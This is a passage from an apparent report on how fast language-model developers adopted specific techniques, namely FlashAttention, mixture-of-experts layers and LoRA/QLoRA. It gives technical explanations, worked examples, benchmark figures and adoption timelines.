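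Measuring the lags to Gopher and PaLM removes some of the distortion. The lags for the three oldest techniques drop to 26, 26 and 14 months, which still looks like a decline, but three cases are too few to establish a trend. These lags are still upper bounds, since an undocumented model may have used a technique earlier.

Many of the recent entries are also the adopter's own inventions. Barnett counts 5 of DeepSeek-V3's 17 innovations as DeepSeek's own work, including latent attention and the balancing method, and warns that developers tend to cite their colleagues. An in-house technique can have a very short lag even if companies are slow to adopt each other's ideas. Latent attention and Meta's scaling laws for Llama 3 each first appeared in the report for a model that used them, so their lag is zero.

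Grouped-query attention is the best evidence in the table for quick adoption, because Google published it and Meta used it in Llama 2 two months later, when it could have waited for Llama 3. But two months is hardly enough time to pretrain a 70-billion-parameter model, tune it and test it for safety, so Meta may well have chosen the design before Google's paper came out. Its engineers may have heard about the idea or had it themselves, since multi-query attention was already public and a compromise between one set of keys and many is an obvious thing to try.

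A better reason to think that adoption could really have become faster is that researchers now test new techniques at much larger scale before they publish. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the RMSNorm paper took about 1.4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and those behind latent attention about 1.6 × 10²³, over a thousand times as many. Across the catalogue, excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the computation used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold each year. A developer who read about RMSNorm in 2019 still had to find out whether it would work in a large model, whereas DeepSeek's report on latent attention described a large model that already used it.

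QK-norm and latent attention, however, show that a technique can still take years to become common. The catalogue covers only what two developers had adopted by the end of 2024, so it omits QK-norm, which they had not yet adopted, and techniques that never succeed. Zhao, Lu and colleagues tested 19 modifications, and only two, one of them HybridNorm, beat the standard model clearly enough to remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Waiting to adopt a technique is often reasonable when most new ideas fail and, as *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reports, most of the successful ones save only a little compute.

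### Who developed the innovations, and what kind they are

Barnett classifies 29 of the 36 innovations (81%) as coming from industry. Academic groups contributed the other seven, including RMSNorm, FlashAttention and AdamW, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in most large training runs. RMSNorm is the only academic contribution among the eight architecture changes. Companies have the chips to test an architecture at scale, and their researchers can argue for it inside the organisation that will train the next model. Industry's share for frontier systems could be higher, because the catalogue leaves out techniques that closed developers use but have not published.

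A few companies account for much of this work. Cottier and colleagues checked 26 industry innovations against the ten largest language models with public documentation as of June 2023. They credited 14 to Google (excluding DeepMind), five to OpenAI and three to Meta. They advise particular caution with these numbers because deciding what counts as an innovation, and which paper it came from, is partly arbitrary. Barnett's list has the same problem. It includes multi-token prediction twice, once for the original paper and once for DeepSeek's version.

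Barnett marks 13 innovations as mathematically equivalent to what they replaced, and none of the eight architecture changes is among them. Nine of the 13 divide a training run among many chips, and the other four make better use of each chip. Although these methods pose no risk to model quality, developers have not always adopted them quickly. Context parallelism, which splits long texts among chips, appeared in a paper in October 2023 and in the Llama 3 report nine months later. GPipe, which places different layers on different chips, dates from November 2018, 68 months before that report. Methods like these are useful only once a model or its texts have outgrown the existing setup, so their lag depends heavily on when a developer decides to build something that large.

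## FlashAttention

FlashAttention computes the 2017 attention formula faster by moving far less data in and out of memory. Researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo published it in 2022. Three more versions have followed, mostly because Nvidia's chips changed.

### The memory bottleneck

A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, has a large memory and a much smaller, faster one on the processor. According to *FlashAttention*, by Dao, Fu and colleagues, the large memory of Nvidia's A100 holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and transfers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. The on-chip memory holds about 20 megabytes, spread over 108 small processors, and transfers about 19 terabytes per second.

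In standard attention on a text of N tokens, the query-key scores form an N by N matrix, which the softmax turns into a second N by N matrix of weights. The GPU writes each matrix to its main memory and then reads it back for the next step.

With N = 8,192, each matrix has 8,192² entries, or about 67 million. At two bytes per entry, that is 134 megabytes for a single head, compared with about 2 megabytes for the head's queries if the head size is 128. Writing and reading both matrices moves about 537 megabytes, which takes 0.36 milliseconds at 1.5 terabytes per second. The multiplications need about 34 billion operations, which an A100 would finish in 0.11 milliseconds at its peak of 312 trillion per second. The chip would spend about three times as long moving these matrices as doing the multiplications.

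Many researchers had tried to speed up attention with approximations that required less arithmetic. Dao and colleagues note that many of these methods were no faster in practice, largely because their designers had overlooked memory traffic.

### Computing the softmax in pieces

FlashAttention splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit on the chip, a method known as tiling. The GPU computes the scores for one block of queries and one block of keys, uses them immediately, and discards them, so it never writes the N by N matrices to the large memory.

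The softmax makes this difficult. It divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials in the whole row, and to avoid overflow the software first subtracts the row's largest score. After one block, the GPU knows neither the final sum nor the final maximum. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running maximum m, a running sum ℓ and a running output O for each query. When block j arrives with scores Sⱼ and values Vⱼ, it updates them:

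mⱼ = max(mⱼ₋₁, largest score in Sⱼ)

ℓⱼ = e^(mⱼ₋₁ − mⱼ) ℓⱼ₋₁ + sum of e^(Sⱼ − mⱼ)

Oⱼ = e^(mⱼ₋₁ − mⱼ) Oⱼ₋₁ + e^(Sⱼ − mⱼ) Vⱼ

The factor e^(mⱼ₋₁ − mⱼ) shrinks the earlier results whenever a larger score turns up. After the last block, the GPU divides O by ℓ. (The 2022 version divided after every block, which gives the same answer with more work.)

Suppose a query has a score of 1 for a token with value 10 and 3 for a token with value 20, and the tokens are in separate blocks. After the first block, m = 1, ℓ = 1 and O = 10. The second block raises m to 3, so the old ℓ and O are multiplied by e⁻², or about 0.135. Then ℓ = 0.135 + 1 = 1.135 and O = 1.35 + 20 = 21.35, so the output is 21.35/1.135 = 18.8. An ordinary softmax gives the tokens weights of 0.119 and 0.881, which produce the same output.

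The backward pass of training, which works out how to adjust the weights, needs the attention matrix again. FlashAttention saves only the output, m and ℓ, and recomputes the scores block by block, so the extra memory that attention needs grows in proportion to N instead of N². In a test with texts of 1,024 tokens, recomputing the scores raised the arithmetic by 13%, but memory traffic fell from 35.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the running time from 35.1 to 11.7 milliseconds.

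Dao and colleagues describe tiling and recomputation as well-established techniques, and Milakov and Gimelshein had published the running softmax in 2018. Dao and colleagues' contribution was to combine these techniques in a single kernel, a program that runs on the GPU, and to show how much time this saved.

### Exact results and the first experiments

FlashAttention doesn't change the attention formula, so developers don't need the kind of training run they would use to check how a change like SwiGLU affects model quality.

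Dao and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 on eight A100s. Training took 9.5 days with the widely used Hugging Face code, 4.7 days with Nvidia's Megatron-LM and 2.7 days with FlashAttention. All three runs ended with the same perplexity, a measure of prediction error. BERT took 17.4 minutes to train with FlashAttention, compared with 20.0 minutes with Nvidia's record-setting code. FlashAttention also trained GPT-2 on texts four times as long in 3.6 days, which was still faster than Megatron-LM on the shorter texts, and the resulting model had a lower perplexity.

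Approximate methods could match FlashAttention's speed. On a set of long-text tasks, FlashAttention ran 2.4 times as fast as the standard transformer, with an average accuracy of 59.8%. Linformer ran 2.5 times as fast, but its average accuracy was 54.9%. Another approximation, Linear Attention, did almost as well as FlashAttention on both measures, but a developer would have had to train a large language model to find out whether that result held at that scale.

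FlashAttention is mathematically exact, but computers round their numbers. Qiu and Yao's *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) describes how rounding FlashAttention's saved output can distort the backward pass. Engineers therefore still test new kernels for bugs and rounding errors, but these tests can be short. When PyTorch's developers added a later version of FlashAttention as an option, they trained Llama 3 70B for 1,000 steps with and without it and checked that the final errors agreed.

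### From paper to PyTorch in ten months

*FlashAttention* appeared in May 2022, and its developers released free code. That June they entered it in MLPerf, an industry contest for training speed. According to *FlashAttention adoption*, the developers' own list of users, it gave the fastest BERT training on cloud machines. Nvidia used techniques from FlashAttention in its BERT entry in the November round.

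When the group compiled the list, about six months after the release, FlashAttention was part of PyTorch's transformer module, Megatron-LM, Microsoft's DeepSpeed and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX, which other groups use to build or run models. Nvidia also used it to speed up GPT inference in its FasterTransformer library. RMSNorm, another academic technique, took 26 months to reach Gopher.

The list doesn't name any frontier system, but it includes a version by Phil Tillet of OpenAI. At least one person there therefore knew about the algorithm long before GPT-4 came out, though this doesn't show that GPT-4 used it. Meta's LLaMA report of February 2023 is better evidence, because it describes an attention kernel that used FlashAttention's backward pass. If LLaMA counts as a frontier system, the lag between publication and first use was at most nine months.

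PyTorch released version 2.0 on March 15, 2023, ten months after the FlashAttention paper (PyTorch, 2023). Its new function, scaled_dot_product_attention, automatically picks the fastest kernel suited to the model and chip. According to PyTorch, users previously had to find FlashAttention and install it separately.

PyTorch said at the time that the early function could use FlashAttention only with 16-bit numbers, head sizes up to 128, and chips of the A100's generation or later. In other cases, the function switched to a different kernel. In PyTorch's *Out of the box acceleration and memory savings of 🤗 decoder models*, tests on Hugging Face models showed training speedups of 10% to 70% and inference speedups of 5% to 20%. These are smaller than the gains on attention alone because a model also spends time on its other layers.

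### New chips and new versions

The first version of FlashAttention reached only 25% to 40% of the A100 chip's peak speed (Dao, 2023, *FlashAttention-2*). An A100 can perform 312 trillion matrix-multiplication operations per second but only 19.5 trillion of other kinds, so each of the others takes as long as 16 matrix-multiplication operations. The second version does fewer of these slower operations and divides long texts among more of the chip's processors. In training a 2.7-billion-parameter model on texts of about 8,000 tokens, each chip performed 80 trillion operations per second without FlashAttention, 175 trillion with version 1 and 225 trillion with version 2.

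| Version | Published | Chip | Top speed (trillion operations per second) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | A100 | 124 | 40% |
| FlashAttention-2 | July 2023 | A100 | 230 | 74% |
| FlashAttention-3 | July 2024 | H100 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | March 2026 | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |

Performance relative to the peak dropped each time Nvidia introduced a new chip, which the steady 70% or so in the last three rows doesn't show. *FlashAttention-3* reports that version 2 reached only 35% of the peak on the H100. One reason was that the H100 had a new instruction for multiplying matrices, and code that used the old one could reach only about two-thirds of the peak. Nvidia then dropped the H100's instruction from the B200, part of its Blackwell generation. Version 3 therefore didn't work on the B200 at all, according to PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*.

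New chips also change which part of the computation is slowest. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) counts the clock cycles for a block of 128 queries and 128 keys with a head size of 128. The two matrix multiplications take 4 × 128³ operations, or about 8.4 million. Each of the H100's processors does 4,096 operations per cycle and needs 2,048 cycles, while each of the B200's does 8,192 and needs 1,024. The softmax needs 128² exponentials, which take 1,024 cycles on both chips because a separate unit computes 16 per cycle. The exponentials therefore take half as long as the multiplications on the H100 and the same time on the B200.

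Version 3 dealt with this by having one group of threads multiply matrices while another computes exponentials. Version 4 keeps this overlap and also computes 10% to 25% of the exponentials on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, using a polynomial approximation. The approximation's largest error is about 0.009%, far below the 0.39% that rounding to 16 bits can introduce anyway. Version 4 also rescales the running output only when the maximum has risen a lot, and at the end it corrects for the skipped steps. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, computes exponentials twice as fast, so the polynomial helps less there.

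### The wait for a mature kernel

NVIDIA announced the H100's first MLPerf training results in November 2022, two months after the chip's first inference results. FlashAttention-3 followed in July 2024, 20 months later.

The wait for Blackwell is harder to measure. Nvidia announced the chips in March 2024, but customers received them later. According to the *FlashAttention-4* blog post, the first code came out eight months before the post. If the post appeared with the paper in March 2026, that code dates from about July 2025. The first code then came about 16 months after Nvidia's announcement, and the paper about 24 months after it. Both waits are somewhat shorter when counted from the time customers had the chips. These two cases give no clear sign that the wait is getting shorter.

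In the meantime, developers could use Nvidia's library, cuDNN, which supported fast attention on Blackwell early on. In the forward pass, version 4 was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13. The FlashAttention team then helped Nvidia add some of its methods to cuDNN, and newer releases perform about as well as version 4. A frontier developer who used cuDNN while waiting therefore lost some speed, but far less than one would expect from the drop in FlashAttention's own utilization.

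Some frontier developers probably had access to FlashAttention-4 well before its paper was published. Meta and xAI supplied computing power for the work, and employees of Meta and Nvidia co-wrote the paper. Other companies may have written private kernels, so the published dates are only upper bounds.

The next adaptation may take less work. Zadouri and colleagues wrote version 4 in Python instead of C++, which cut the time to compile the forward kernel from 55 seconds to 2.5, so engineers can try changes faster. Researchers have also begun to use AI agents to search for better attention kernels, as in *AVO* (2026).

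### Improvements in autumn 2026

After version 4, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, draft, September 2026) removed the running maximum in some cases. Subtracting the same number from every score in a row doesn't change the softmax weights, as long as the exponentials stay within the range that the chip can represent. If the software subtracts a fixed number instead of the running maximum, the GPU never has to rescale earlier results.

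Across 24 test cases on a B200, the kernel was on average 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4. It reached a top speed of 1,787 trillion operations per second, compared with 1,583 trillion for FlashAttention-4 on the same machine. Most of the gain came in attention where every token can attend to every other. In causal attention, which most language models use and where tokens attend only to earlier ones, the average gain was 3.1%, and the forward pass was 1.5% slower.

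The new kernel is also less precise. Its worst-case relative error in the query gradients was about 1.5%, compared with 0.24% for version 4. Both kernels passed the team's accuracy tests, but those tests used random inputs and did not include training a language model. *MpFA* (2026), another September paper, goes further, using 4-bit numbers for queries and keys and 8-bit numbers for values. With rounding that coarse, developers can no longer assume that model quality is unaffected and have to test it.

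## Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts gives a model more parameters without much more computation per token. Google researchers published its modern form in January 2017, five months before the transformer paper, but it did not become the usual design for leading models until about 2025. By comparison, FlashAttention was part of PyTorch within ten months of its paper.

### How the layer works

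A mixture-of-experts layer takes the place of a transformer's feed-forward network. It contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small network called the router. The router multiplies a token's vector x by a learned matrix to get one score per expert. The layer keeps the k highest scores, turns them into weights with the softmax function, and runs only those k experts. It then adds up their outputs:

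y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its weight. If k is 2 and four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first two process the token with weights 0.73 and 0.27, and the chip does not run the other two.

The model's total size includes every expert, but the computation for each token depends mostly on the experts that token uses. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so DeepSeek-V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same total size would need about 1.3 trillion. DeepSeek-V3's layers also add shared experts to the formula above, which process every token alongside the eight experts that the router picks.

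Extra parameters help even though most are idle at any moment. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) varied the number of experts while keeping the computation per word roughly constant. A model with four experts, all always active, did about as well as an ordinary network. A model with 4,096 experts, four active at a time, had 24% lower perplexity.

The router doesn't seem to choose experts by subject, despite their name. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, has eight experts per layer and uses two per token. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, found that it used nearly the same mix of experts for biology papers, philosophy papers and preprints from the arXiv server. The choice seemed to depend more on syntax. For example, the word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert.

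### Keeping the experts equally busy

Without correction, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues found that this imbalance reinforces itself, because the experts that receive more tokens improve faster and the router picks them more often. The neglected experts learn little. Different chips usually hold different experts, so some chips also sit idle while others fall behind.

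The traditional remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for imbalance that developers add to the prediction error during training. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used this one for a layer with N experts:

penalty = α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert. With four experts and perfectly even routing, N · Σ fᵢPᵢ equals 1. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the expression equals 4. Fedus and colleagues set α to 0.01, which was enough to balance the load. A much larger value would train the router more for balance than for predicting text.

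The penalty doesn't guarantee balance, so developers also limit how many tokens an expert may process:

capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 1,024 tokens, eight experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can process up to 160 tokens. If the router assigns 200 tokens to one expert, 40 of them skip the layer and continue unchanged along the residual stream. Raising the capacity factor lets fewer tokens skip the layer but reserves memory and computation that often go unused. In the Switch Transformer experiments, usually less than 1% of tokens skipped a layer.

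DeepSeek-V3 mainly uses a method that avoids the conflict between balance and prediction. Each expert has a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts but ignores when computing their weights. After each training step, the software slightly lowers the bias of every overloaded expert and raises the bias of every underused one. Suppose two experts with scores of 0.80 and 0.78 compete for the last of the eight places. If overuse has lowered the first expert's bias to −0.05 and the second's is 0, the router chooses the second but still computes its weight from its original score of 0.78. DeepSeek kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. It reports that no token skipped a layer during training.

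### Instability, traffic and memory

Training can become unstable because a tiny change in the scores can switch a token from one expert to another, and rounding errors make such changes more common. Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues at Google trained a trillion-parameter model for *GShard* (2020) but left out its results because of numerical problems. When Fedus and colleagues used 16-bit numbers throughout, training broke down. Using 32-bit numbers only inside the router solved this without reducing speed. Their 395-billion-parameter model, which did far more computation per token than their others, was still unstable at times.

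When Du, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained GLaM, a later Google model, they skipped any update that contained invalid numbers and returned to an earlier saved version of the model when the error jumped. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier version while training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens.

Large models also spread their experts over many chips. At every mixture-of-experts layer, the system sends each token's vector to the chips with the chosen experts and collects the results. In training DeepSeek-V3, this communication would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek trained on servers with eight chips each, and links within a server were about three times as fast as links between servers, so it let each token go to at most four servers. It also scheduled the work so that chips could compute on some data while sending other data.

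Memory is the main difficulty at inference. The router may pick any expert for the next token, so the chips must hold all of them. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, which exceeds the 640 gigabytes available on eight 80-gigabyte chips. Mixtral needs about as much computation per token as a 13-billion-parameter model but as much memory as a 47-billion-parameter one.

A chip may also have to load an expert's weights for only a handful of tokens, which is slow. While preparing a translation model for cloud use, Kim, Fahim and colleagues at Microsoft and Nvidia found that a simple mixture-of-experts implementation could run up to 30 times slower than a dense model with the same vector sizes (*Who Says Elephants Can't Run*, 2022). They grouped tokens by expert, stored the expert weights as 4-bit numbers and stopped processing sentences that were already complete. Together,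 these changes let the model process up to 26 times as many tokens per second.

### From 1991 to DeepSeek-V3

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced mixtures of experts in 1991. In early versions the mixture was the whole model, but in 2013 David Eigen and colleagues put mixtures inside a deeper network. Shazeer, Hinton and colleagues then made these mixture layers sparse, so that a layer could have thousands of experts but run only a few at a time. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters. It was a recurrent network, a design the transformer soon replaced.

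Google researchers moved the mixture-of-experts layer into the transformer. By June 2020 Lepikhin and colleagues had built a 600-billion-parameter model that translated 100 languages into English. It trained for four days on 2,048 processor cores and scored an average of 13.5 BLEU points higher than separate models for each language. A dense model with 2.3 billion parameters trained for six weeks on the same number of cores and scored 6.1 points higher than the separate models.

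The Switch Transformer followed in January 2021. Its largest version had 1.6 trillion parameters and reached a given prediction error four times as fast as T5-XXL, a dense model with 11 billion parameters. Its scores on practical tasks were less convincing. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the 395-billion-parameter version scored 87.5, compared with 89.3 for T5, although the Switch model had trained on only about half as much text.

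In December 2021, GLaM provided stronger evidence for mixture-of-experts models. Du and colleagues compared it with GPT-3 on 29 tasks, giving each model one worked example per task. GLaM averaged 65.5 and GPT-3 61.6, and GLaM used about half as much computation per token. GLaM had 96.6 billion active parameters, while the earlier Google models had only about 1.5 billion despite their enormous total parameter counts.

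| Model | Date | Months since January 2017 | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard translation model | June 2020 | 41 | 600 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.3% |
| Largest Switch Transformer | January 2021 | 48 | 1.6 trillion | 1.5 billion | 0.1% |
| GLaM | December 2021 | 59 | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | 8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 83 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
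| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 95 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |

The technique reached a widely used open-weight model with Mixtral. Mixtral used less than a fifth as many active parameters as Llama 2 70B but outscored it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 70.6% to 69.9%, and led by more on code and mathematics. In December 2023 it was the best open-weight model on a public ranking based on human votes, though well behind GPT-4.

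Meta still chose a dense design for its 405-billion-parameter model in July 2024. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models*, a 2025 survey, describes the company's switch to mixture-of-experts layers in the next generation, Llama 4.

### Becoming the default

Around the end of 2025, NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models* reported that the ten highest-ranked open models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard all used a mixture-of-experts design. It also reported that over 60% of that year's open releases used one, as did nearly all leading frontier models since early 2025. NVIDIA sells hardware that suits these models, so it has an interest in their success. But anyone can check the designs of the open models, and ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* gives the same account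 of the major open-weight releases of 2025 and 2026.

The evidence about closed models is much weaker. In an April 2026 blog post, Digital Applied (2026) described them as rumoured to be mixture-of-experts models, except for Anthropic's Claude.

Open-weight developers kept using mixture-of-experts models in 2026 and generally activated a smaller share of each model's parameters than before. Raschka notes that Trinity Large, which the American start-up Arcee AI released in January, uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token. Digital Applied puts DeepSeek V4-Pro at 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, or 3.1%. By mid-year, Labellerr's *7 Top Mixture of Experts AI Models for Developers in 2026* (2026) described the design as dominant in every serious open-weight release, including GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3. In August, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures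 in Large Language Models* (2026) surveyed continuing work on the old problems of routing, load balancing and spreading experts over chips.

The first-use lag is 59 months if GLaM counts as a frontier system, which seems fair given its results against GPT-3. The lag to first use in a product is 74 months if the leak about GPT-4 is right, or 85 months if only Google's official statement about Gemini 1.5 counts. The default lag is about 96 months if Nvidia's date of early 2025 is right, or 107 months if measured to December 2025, when the top ten were all mixture-of-experts models. Counting from the Switch Transformer instead would shorten each lag by 48 months.

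### Why it took so long

Google's secrecy or caution may explain part of the gap between the first strong mixture-of-experts model and the first known product. Google trained very large models of this kind (GShard, the Switch Transformer and GLaM) years before it announced Gemini 1.5. These were research models, though, and aren't evidence that Google was using the technique in products without disclosing it. Secrecy or caution also can't explain why Google went back to a dense design for PaLM, which it presented four months after GLaM.

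The evidence suggests that the gains also appear at small scale. Fedus and colleagues saw improvements with as few as two experts. At DeepMind, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues trained 168 models for *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) and found that routing helped at every size they tried, but less as models grew. They predicted that the best of their three routing methods would stop helping at a base size of about 900 billion parameters, and the other two at about 85 billion. They recommended routing for models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. A developer planning a model the size of GPT-3 could reasonably have concluded that routing wasn't worth the extra trouble.

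Two years later, in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that the advantage over dense models grows with scale. Clark and colleagues had trained every model on 130 billion tokens, too few for the largest ones, and had kept each expert as big as the feed-forward network it replaced. Krajewski and colleagues varied the amount of training and used smaller experts. Their largest model had only 3.7 billion parameters, so their predictions for frontier models are long extrapolations. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites later work on models with more than 50 billion parameters that also favours mixture-of-experts models. GPT-4 and Mixtral were already out when Krajewski and colleagues published, so their result can't have prompted the first wave of adoption.

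The number of users a company had may have mattered more to its adoption of mixture-of-experts models than the size of the model. A company that serves many people at once can fill each expert with tokens from different conversations, which spreads the memory the experts need over all of those conversations. "Mixtral of Experts" (Jiang et al., 2024) notes that these models suit large batches better than single requests. Few companies had enough traffic to do this before ChatGPT.

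Missing software held back developers outside Google. Lepikhin and colleagues had to extend a compiler to divide their model among Google's own chips. Comparable tools for Nvidia's chips came later. The bibliography *‘MoE NN’ tag* lists DeepSpeed-MoE, Tutel and MegaBlocks, which appeared in January, June and November 2022. Mistral released Mixtral 13 months after MegaBlocks and helped add MegaBlocks code to vLLM, a popular program for serving models. This timing is consistent with a delay caused by missing software, as is the 30-fold slowdown that Kim and colleagues measured. But Google had its own tools by 2020, and Meta chose a dense design in 2024, when good software was available to everyone.

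The simplicity of dense models better explains both of those decisions. Fedus and colleagues attributed the limited use of sparse models first to the huge success of scaling dense ones, and then to complexity, training difficulties and communication overhead. GPT-3 had shown that a developer could get a much better model by making a dense one bigger. Meta gave a similar reason in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), writing that it chose a dense model "to maximize training stability". Its researchers had published a large study of mixture-of-experts models in December 2021, so they knew the alternative well. Meta's explanation is the most direct evidence available, because it comes from a leading developer that had the money, software and experience to use the technique.

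## LoRA and cheap fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains only a small correction to a finished model. This makes it much easier to try than mixture-of-experts, which usually requires developers to pretrain a new model. Microsoft researchers published LoRA and its code in June 2021, but it became popular only about a year and a half later.

### How the correction works

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, instead froze the original weights and added the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to some of the weight matrices. If W is a frozen matrix and x is the input, the layer computes:

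h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The small number r is the rank of the correction. BA has the same shape as W, but each of its rows is a weighted sum of the r rows of A. For example, suppose r is 1, B is a column containing 1 and 2, and A is the row (3, 4). Then BA has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Both are multiples of A's only row, as every row of BA must be when r is 1, whereas full fine-tuning could change each row of W independently.

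A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, A and B have 32,768 each, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues expected this to be enough because earlier research had found that fine-tuning could work by adjusting a model in relatively few directions. They set B to zero at the start, so the model initially behaves as it did before fine-tuning.

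Most of the savings are in memory. For each weight it trains, the usual training algorithm also stores a gradient, which indicates how to change the weight, and two running averages. LoRA needs these only for A and B. For GPT-3, this cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

After training, a developer can compute W + BA once and use the result as the new weight matrix, so the merged model runs as fast as the original. Earlier methods added small layers called adapters, which slowed a version of GPT-2 by 21% to 30% on single short requests. To switch tasks in LoRA, the developer subtracts BA and adds a different correction. LoRA's matrices, now also called adapters, took up 35 megabytes for one customized version of GPT-3. Storing 100 such versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including one 350-gigabyte copy of the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for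 100 full copies.

A merged model can serve only one task at a time. A company with many customers can keep the adapters separate, compute Wx for a whole batch of requests together, and then add each request's correction. Hu and colleagues mentioned this option, and in 2023 researchers built Punica, a system that does this. Keeping adapters separate can slow responses, though. In records from a commercial image service, *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) found 66.1% higher latency with one adapter than with none.

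### The experiments on GPT-3

Hu and colleagues tested LoRA by fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to turn questions into database queries (WikiSQL), judge whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), and summarize conversations (SAMSum).

| Method | Trained parameters | WikiSQL accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy | SAMSum score (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 73.8% | 89.5% | 52.0 |
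| Extra adapter layers | 40.1 million | 73.2% | 91.5% | 53.2 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 73.4% | 91.7% | 53.8 |
| LoRA | 37.7 million | 74.0% | 91.6% | 53.4 |

WikiSQL results varied by about half a point between runs, so LoRA and full fine-tuning were effectively tied on that task. LoRA did better on the other two, although better-chosen training settings might have helped full fine-tuning. The rank hardly mattered. With LoRA applied to the query and value matrices, WikiSQL accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. All three tasks were fairly narrow, and Hu and colleagues warned that a small rank might not be enough to teach a model a new language.

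### QLoRA

LoRA still has to keep the frozen weights in memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, May 2023) reduced the memory this takes by storing those weights as 4-bit numbers. The weights of a 65-billion-parameter model take up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 32.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

QLoRA divides the weights into blocks of 64 and scales each block to fit between −1 and 1. It then rounds each weight to one of the 16 values that 4 bits can represent, which are closer together near zero because most trained weights are small. The scaling factors would add half a bit per weight, so QLoRA compresses them too, which saves about 3 gigabytes on the 65-billion-parameter model. For each multiplication, the software converts the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits. Only the adapter, which stays at 16 bits, changes during training.

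Full fine-tuning of the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, needed more than 780 gigabytes of memory. QLoRA needed less than 48 gigabytes, which fits on one professional GPU. Rounding the model's weights did little harm to accuracy. Across four sizes of LLaMA and two training datasets, the average score on the knowledge test MMLU was 53.1% with QLoRA and 53.0% with 16-bit LoRA.

Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to train a family of chatbots called Guanaco. The largest took 24 hours to train on one GPU and reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on 80 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. But the researchers warned that such tests were not trustworthy. On a larger set of 953 prompts, GPT-4 ranked ChatGPT slightly higher.

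### Waiting for models worth adapting

The timing suggests that LoRA was waiting mainly for good models that people could download.

| Date | Event | Months after the LoRA paper |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Hu and colleagues publish LoRA | 0 |
| August 2022 | Stability AI releases the image model Stable Diffusion | 14 |
| November 2022 | Hugging Face publishes the code of its PEFT library | 17 |
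| December 2022 | Simo Ryu releases LoRA code for Stable Diffusion | 18 |
| February 2023 | Meta releases LLaMA to researchers, and Hugging Face announces PEFT | 20 |
| March 2023 | Eric Wang releases Alpaca-LoRA, a fine-tuned LLaMA | 21 |
| May 2023 | Dettmers and colleagues publish QLoRA | 23 |

LoRA reduced the computing resources needed for fine-tuning most on GPT-3, which outsiders couldn't download. Hu and colleagues released adapters only for three small language models, GPT-2, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Ryu applied LoRA to Stable Diffusion within four months of its release, and image-model users began to train adapters for particular styles and characters. Alpaca-LoRA applied the technique to LLaMA about a month after that model's release. It used examples that Stanford researchers had just released for training LLaMA to follow instructions, and it could train within hours on one consumer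 GPU.

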